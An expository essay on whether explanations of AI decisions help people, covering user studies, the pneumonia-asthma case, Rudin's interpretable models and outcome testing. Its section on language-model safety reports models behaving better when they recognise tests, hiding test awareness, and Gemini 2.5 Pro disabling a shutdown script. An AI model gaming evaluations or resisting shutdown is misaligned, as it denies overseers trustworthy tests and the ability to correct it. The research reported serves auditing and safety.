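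Prose explanations from language models might be easier to use than weights or heatmaps. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. All of them saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

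People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but none of the explanation styles changed their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the additional agreement was with wrong predictions, which cancelled out the benefit of following more right ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with text from newer models and did not expect substantially different results.

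*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.1 and found a small improvement. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

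Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone, 63.9% with an explanation and 66.9% with everything. Averaged over both ways of presenting the verdicts, explanations significantly increased the odds of a correct decision, by about 16%. But participants did not get better at recognising wrong advice. Those who saw everything followed right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8% with the verdict alone, but they overrode wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. They made more correct decisions because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Following it every time would have given them 75% accuracy.

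Two other experiments added the explanation after people had already seen the AI's answer. In one, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not significant.

In the other, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, their accuracy slipped to 48.8%, but their confidence rose. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, so these results deserve less weight than those of the larger trials.

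The following table compares accuracy with and without explanations in the experiments that reported both. For the beer reviews, both groups also saw the AI's confidence.

| Task | AI advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 89% | 88% |
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased models | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
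| Used-car prices | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Answers shown in stages | 49.8% | 48.8% |

The changes range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of about 2. As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that adding explanations to AI advice improves decisions slightly on average. There is much less evidence that explanations help people notice wrong advice, which was the reason for providing them. In the larger experiments that separated right advice from wrong, people given explanations mostly just agreed with the AI more.

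### Why explanations rarely expose bad advice

One reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people became more likely to agree with a claim after hearing an explanation, even a wrong one. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its explanations. Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy because a language model can write an equally confident paragraph for a right answer and a wrong one.

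The used-car experiment shows that details about how a system reached its answer can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts based on the photograph and the specifications agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but people followed the AI more when they saw the two verdicts agree. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

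Checking an explanation also takes effort. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering study in which participants opened any of the sources behind an answer only 22% to 28% of the time. Longer explanations can make this worse by giving people too much to read. In the apartment experiments, the full eight-feature formula led to larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other presentations did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy reading the formula failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

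An explanation may not help even a careful reader verify the answer. For example, a loan officer might learn that low income lowered an applicant's score by 40 points. That describes the model's calculation but doesn't show whether the applicant would repay. An explanation that quotes a payslip is more useful because the officer can check the payslip. The explanation must also describe the model correctly, or even a careful check could mislead the officer.

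People's own ability at the task also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues compared two tasks from an earlier study, and the AI was 73% accurate on both. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations may be least useful to people who are bad at the task, even though they need the most help, because they will struggle to judge the reasons for an answer.

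### Designs that encourage people to check

Supporters of explanations can reply that most experiments tested poor designs. Participants usually saw a recommendation together with an argument for it, and had little reason to think for themselves. Several alternative designs try to change this.

One approach is cognitive forcing, which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the third apartment experiment, 999 participants estimated all the prices before the researchers introduced the model. People who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because it is between separate experiments. Mishra and colleagues report that other research also found less over-reliance with cognitive forcing, but that it required more effort. A lender could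 make loan officers record a decision first, though this would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Flagging unusual cases may take less work. In the fourth apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note that pointed out an apartment's unusual layout but contained no information about the model's reasoning. With this note, people who saw the formula were no longer noticeably worse at correcting the mistake. Software could produce similar warnings for loan files that differ greatly from past ones.

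Another proposal is to show evidence against the recommendation as well as for it. Bansal and colleagues tested a version that always explained the AI's top answer and, when the AI's confidence was low, also explained the second most likely one. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions overall. Some may have doubted the AI without being able to work out the right answer themselves.

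The evidence on stating uncertainty is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing people a model's uncertainty improved their decisions compared with showing the prediction alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing confidence across their larger set of studies. A confidence score can also mislead people if the model makes mistakes when its confidence is high. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures in that comparison could reduce over-reliance but made people slower.

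The type of explanation may also matter. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text. In both, showing people similar past cases improved their overall performance, while highlighting the important inputs did not. A loan officer, for example, may find it easier to compare an applicant with earlier borrowers than to interpret input weights. But Haag found no significant difference between explanation types across a larger group of studies, so the advantage of similar cases may not extend to other tasks.

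Giving people the underlying evidence helps them verify an AI's answer more directly. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants saw reasons for the verdict, reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or no real explanation, and everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. They named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right. Those who saw explanations opened the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate.

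Their ratings don't show that the documents led to better decisions. In a pre-test with no time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. That is a sensible way to check a claim, but it means the AI contributes little beyond finding the documents.

Feedback could help people learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the studies from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also received feedback after each case, the combination did better by 0.30, although that estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no benefit.

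None of those studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback also does not guarantee that explanations will help. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. told participants the correct answer after every case, and explanations still did not improve overall accuracy. Berger et al. call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

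Even if those experiments succeed, feedback will be hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

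## Explanations as a tool for developers and auditors

On one view, explanations chiefly serve people who can change or inspect a model. A developer, for example, can find out much sooner than a loan officer whether an explanation was useful. If the explanation suggests that a credit model relies on an input it should ignore, the developer can remove that input, retrain the model and compare the results.

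A developer might discover that the lender's network gives lower scores to applications sent at night, an irrelevant cue. An auditor could compare attributions for thousands of applicants to see whether postcodes count mainly against one ethnic group. An analyst might use the model to learn something new about borrowers. Except for justification, Adadi and Berrada's four reasons for explaining a model apply mostly to people in these jobs.

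Explanations for developers and auditors can be technical. Some can be wrong without doing much harm, because a developer can check a suspected fault by changing the model. It is more serious if none of the explanations reveal a fault, because nobody will then look for it.

### How a model learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients

The best-known case began with a research project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly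 chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the system produced an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. When the researchers asked the project's doctors about it, the doctors thought the pattern in the data was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious risk factor.

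Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of these patients would die at home and 5% in intensive care, compared with 11% of all pneumonia patients. A model trained on hospital records would learn the 5% figure and classify asthma patients as low-risk. A hospital that followed this classification would send them home, where 20% would die.

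Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The rule would even have made the predictions for those patients more accurate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks, too, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. They could correct this in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, a network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women received more aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

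Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or temperature, and a few heat maps for pairs of inputs that interact. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but the researchers could repair it by deleting or redrawing the asthma term.

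They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, a pattern the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing the model.

Reading the curves also taught them about the data. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120, which hospital staff had apparently treated as normal and entered as zero. The predicted risk also jumped at about age 67, which might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. Another jump at 86 could mean that doctors treated older patients differently, or it could be an error in the model.

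Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use, because an insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they normally receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. An explanation can show that a model treats asthma as protective, but someone who knows both the medicine and the intended use has to recognise the danger.

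The case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal faults that accuracy tests miss. It is weaker evidence for post-hoc methods such as LIME, because the researchers found the fault in a model they could read directly. Readability also has limits. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. In the paper, they examined its predictions for three patients rather than trying to go through the whole model.

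### Who receives explanations in practice

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. They also wanted to know which features they could drop, and one organisation wanted to check whether the features that had changed since training were the ones that mattered most to the model.

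Financial firms also wanted explanations for the internal audits that regulations required for every model. They wanted to make small changes to a model's inputs and look for unexpectedly large changes in its output, which can be a sign of instability. Such a test would flag the loan formula, because one extra pound of income at the threshold adds 30 points to an applicant's score, or 50 if the applicant has a clean payment history.

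The other thirty or so interviewees described how their organisations already used explanations. Engineers and research scientists were the most common audience, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, was the most popular method, and nobody reported deploying a method that explained a model as a whole.

Bhatt and colleagues list eight of these deployments. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators received them in the other three. None was for the people the decisions were about. In one deployment, a healthcare organisation used counterfactuals to explain a model concerned with access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactuals for the people a decision affects, but here engineers received them.

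The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental correlation. An engineer can investigate such a disagreement, but it might just confuse a customer. Finding influential training examples could be too slow to do in real time, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate. Some explanations might also let outsiders reconstruct private data. More generally, organisations had no clear way to decide why they wanted an explanation. One research scientist said that managers had strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a formality.

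These interviews are good evidence of why companies hesitate to show explanations to customers, but they can't establish what share of explanations reach engineers today. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit. The interviews also predate the widespread use of chatbots, which give their users explanations in ordinary language.

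Engineers can misunderstand explanations too. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often trusted explanation tools too much and misused them. It also cites Brachman and colleagues, who showed that engineers with different backgrounds and tasks need different explanations.

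An explanation that is useful to engineers may not be useful to the people they give it to. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes engineers who give managers or doctors a ranked list of influential inputs and believe they have explained the model. The managers or doctors want to know why one input outranks another, whether the data are reliable and what would happen if they intervened. Caruana's researchers avoided this problem by taking the asthma rule to the doctors and asking what could have caused it.

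### What researchers publish and what practitioners can check

Developers and auditors who use explanations to find faults need to know whether the explanation methods work. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have kept inventing these methods without first deciding what they should achieve or how to test them. They support this with a survey of published papers and a survey of people who use the methods.

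The first survey covered 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods and 56% tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation correctly describes the model. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability, and 11% included a user study.

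To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. That is accurate enough to support the finding that most papers propose new methods, but the two 11% figures are less certain because the 12% error rate is as large as they are. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes machine learning researchers rather than everyone who studies explanations. A smaller check found user studies in about 19% of papers from a computer vision conference and about 20% of papers from a language-processing conference.

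The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. They could choose more than one answer to many of the questions.

| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Goal | Enhance trust | 58.8% |
| Goal | Debug or improve the model | 52.9% |
| Goal | Comply with regulations | 8.8% |
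| Audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
| Audience | Experts in other fields | 50.0% |
| Audience | Non-experts | 29.4% |
| Difficulty | Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Difficulty | Hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Difficulty | Hard to fit into existing work | 38.2% |
| Benefit | Helped significantly | 44.1% |
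| Benefit | Helped moderately | 32.4% |

These answers only partly support the view that explanations are mainly for developers. Machine learning specialists were the most common audience, but half of respondents also had other experts in mind, and trust was a more common goal than debugging. The low figure for compliance may not apply to banks or hospitals, because 70.6% of respondents worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry.

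Of the 34 respondents, 26 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, and 15 did not know how to check their quality. At least seven people were therefore in both groups. Their projects may well have benefited, but they had no reliable way to know whether the explanations were correct.

The checks that people did use have a weakness when the goal is debugging. The most common, used by 44.1%, was to compare an explanation with expert knowledge. Another 14.7% did no check but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Both approaches could have led the pneumonia researchers to dismiss the asthma rule, which contradicted what doctors believed but correctly described what the system had learned. A developer looking for faults needs explanations that can be surprising, and a way to tell whether a surprise reflects the model or an error in the explanation.

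Moshkovitz and colleagues urge caution about the reported benefits because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and because Kaur and colleagues showed that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left nine people who used only inherently interpretable models out of the main results, because questions about checking post-hoc methods did not fit their experience. Seven of the nine said the models had helped significantly and two said moderately, but nine people are too few for a useful comparison.

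They want researchers to state what an explanation is for and who will use it, make claims that an experiment could disprove, and test the method on that use. Researchers would also need evidence that an automated quality score measures something useful. For instance, a researcher who thinks stable explanations help people debug models would have to show that people fix more faults when the stability score is higher. They don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and they exempt work that studies a model's internals purely for scientific understanding.

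Some researchers might say that existing methods are too flawed to build on and should be replaced with new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that new methods would need clear goals and tests too. They accept that quick, informal work can give practitioners useful results sooner, but expect careful foundations to achieve more in the long run. That is a prediction, and their own survey offers some support for the informal approach, since most respondents had already found it helpful.

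Their third reply is more convincing. Deep learning advanced for years before anyone had a good theory of it, so explainability might do the same. But deep learning researchers could measure their progress, because a better image classifier made fewer mistakes on a standard test. Explainability has no comparable measure, so researchers can publish new methods for years without knowing whether the methods are improving.

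### Looking inside language models to judge their safety

Developers of large language models now also look for faults because they need to know whether a model will behave safely in situations they haven't tested. A model that behaves well in tests might do so for the wrong reasons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped to address this problem by working out how a whole network operates, using tools such as the sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis described earlier.

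Two leading laboratories now give less priority to fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had long pursued this goal, but over the past year has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Developers can learn less than before from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring a model's internal activations could reveal problems that its text does not. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

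A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change in Google DeepMind's team. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems. Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

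Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so 8% may not be the true rate, but the increase showed that good test results had hidden a fault, as in the pneumonia case.

The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders matches what Moshkovitz and colleagues say about the wider field. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these tools rebuilt a network's activations from a small number of concepts, but later concluded that this accuracy was a poor guide to whether the tools were useful. They learned more from practical tests. The team had expected detectors built from sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Although the tools were still good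 at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal, the team gave them lower priority.

Simple methods sometimes worked better. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutting down took priority over its task, it always complied. This approach works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which Lindsey considers less likely in newer models.

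Nanda and colleagues accept that the field may miss some breakthroughs if it concentrates on near-term problems, because major discoveries often come from open-ended research. Members of their team disagree about the right balance. Nanda and colleagues argue that a shift towards practical problems would do more good at present, because researchers already find curiosity-driven work more attractive.

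Auditors have begun to use newer explanation tools on real models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have preserved much of the information. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

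In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to study "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the model questions could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

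### What the people affected gain

The main objection to using explanations this way is that it does not directly help the people a model affects. For example, a refused applicant learns nothing when the lender's engineers study a chart of Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues saw a gap between the goal of transparency and explanations that mostly serve an organisation's own staff.

Supporters can reply that people benefit from a better model even if they never see an explanation. A pneumonia patient with asthma needs the hospital to admit them, and that can happen without the patient knowing that someone corrected a term in a model. One correction can also protect thousands of patients, including those who would never have asked for an explanation or known how to challenge the decision.

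The reply is convincing for faults that developers want to fix. A lender has a commercial reason to correct a model that turns away good borrowers, but less reason to correct one that is unfair but profitable. Its engineers may not tell anyone outside the company if they find such a problem. Independent auditors could help if they have enough access to the model and can make the company act on what they find.

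A lender that corrects every fault it finds still has obligations to the people it has already refused. Improving Dun & Bradstreet's scoring would not have told CK why the mobile operator refused the contract or given CK a way to contest the refusal.

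## The case for interpretable models or outcome testing instead

Most explanations that engineers study and lenders send out come from post-hoc methods applied to models nobody can read. Some critics think organisations should avoid relying on these explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for serious decisions, so that they don't need separate explanations. The philosopher Alex John London and others would accept an unreadable model that had passed proper tests, and they think the demand for explanations can distract from the testing.

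### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by its owner. To explain one, developers usually build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong about some cases, because if it were right about all of them, developers could use it instead of the black box. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

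An imitation can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether police will arrest someone again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Race still mattered in that model after they accounted for age and criminal history, so they accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. It appears to be non-linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear imitation could give weight to race because it misrepresents how the other two affect the score. The claim that COMPAS rated defendants high-risk because they were black might then be false, even if the imitation predicted their scores well.

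Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, so neither shows why the network classified the photograph as a husky. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models whose own rules serve as the explanation.

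The claim that explanations must be wrong is convincing for explanations that imitate the model. In the loan example, the first LIME surrogate was exact for the applicant and the nearest profiles but 20 points too low for the ideal one. Other explanations, such as the counterfactual "A higher income would have won approval", don't imitate the model. This one is incomplete but true of the loan formula, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once more. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that the smallest useful change may differ from person to person and depend on facts outside the database.

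*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make those decisions more accurate. The experiments on reliance only weakly support the claim about accuracy, since explanations improved decisions only slightly on average.

### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's main example of an alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from Florida data. The user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies.

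| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| More than three earlier offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two earlier offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. A defendant can check the age and record it used, and a lawyer can argue that a two-year difference in age shouldn't matter so much.

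CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

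On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions. COMPAS also does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know the score leaves it out.

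This comparison is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from a secret and complicated tool. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin also argues that accurate and readable models should be common. Any dataset is finite, so many different models can fit it about equally well. For example, a lender that tests two models on 1,000 past loans has little reason to prefer one that makes 200 mistakes to one that makes 203. Rudin calls the collection of nearly best models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model simple enough to read.

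The argument depends on the set being large, which Rudin suspects is common but does not prove for any particular task. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can require difficult computation and expert knowledge. Choosing it also does not settle whether a given refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues treated disagreement among equally good models as a reason to review a decision, and that reason still applies when the lender's chosen model is readable.

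The evidence from data with meaningful columns, such as income or age, mostly supports Rudin. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize. Another team, Caruana and colleagues, found in their pneumonia research that a readable model slightly outperformed random forests.

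Readable models can help developers improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models, which helped them notice and correct errors in the data.

More recent evidence from medical imaging does little to settle the question. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in 2026, found that only 18.8% of studies included any explanation. Those studies scored 0.916 on a measure of how well the software outlined tumours, compared with 0.891 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of them used Grad-CAM, which could not have made the trained model less accurate because it leaves the model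 unchanged. The comparison therefore does not show how well interpretable models would perform.

Images are a harder case for Rudin's argument because single pixels mean little. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head and throat to those of a typical clay-colored sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. The matches are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. But ordinary network layers still process the image before the comparison, so a user can see that the network found two throats similar without knowing exactly why.

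Savulescu, Babic and Cohen praise simple models where developers can build them, but say that this is difficult for text and images. Large language models are the clearest example, because nobody has built a model that can converse and write like a chatbot but is simple enough for people to follow. Rudin's argument still applies to how organisations use these models, since a lender that has income and payment history in a table does not need one to score applicants.

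Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Its main difficulty is that failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. The weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would be easier to enforce and would show regulators how much accuracy the black box added.

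### Asking for results instead of reasons

London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to do without explanations. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces involved, but doctors know much less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps.

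Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

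London concludes that tested accuracy should count for more than explainability. If doctors choose a readable model that misses more cases of a disease, some patients will die as a result. London proposes approving each AI system for specific uses, much as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would test a system on data from varied settings, compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards.

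London draws a different lesson from the asthma case. Hospitals could have used the pneumonia model to find patients who needed more than the usual care. Using it to decide who could go home would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. London adds that a readable model can encourage this kind of mistake, because people may take its patterns for causes.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also doubt that current methods can deliver the trust and transparency that supporters expect in health care, and would put more weight on validation. They don't reject all uses of explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

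In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) objects more generally that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper lists several things people might want to understand, including the prediction, the model's workings and the justification for the result. Understanding one does not guarantee understanding another. For example, a person who answered a question by describing which of their neurons had fired would have given a cause of their answer but not a reason for it.

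Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that goal. For example, a lender can compare approval and error rates across ethnic groups without understanding its model. This is a good reason to state the goal first, as Buchholz also recommends. But some goals are harder to separate from explanation. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what it was based on, which group statistics don't show. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

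### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison with drugs works best for systems that have been tested in the kind of trial London describes. A randomised trial shows what happens to patients who take a drug, whereas an accuracy test on old records, which the asthma model would have passed, shows only whether a model's predictions match what happened under past treatment.

The case for relying on tests is weaker in practice than in principle because many medical AI systems have not even been tested broadly for accuracy. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that few studies used data from external hospitals. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from the same year, still lists external and prospective validation as a priority.

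The conditions in which a model is used can also change after testing. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that responded to the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to the patient's lungs. Such a network could do well in tests at one hospital, then become less accurate if the hospital bought new equipment. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even an explanation of a black box, would have exposed the problem. Testing at several hospitals might also have revealed it, but only if they used their machines differently.

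Some AI systems pose a problem for outcome testing because, unlike drugs, they can behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Monitoring works well only when someone eventually learns the right answer. A hospital can often find out within weeks whether a diagnosis was correct, but a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly rejects a whole group, the lender's records may contain almost no evidence of the mistake.

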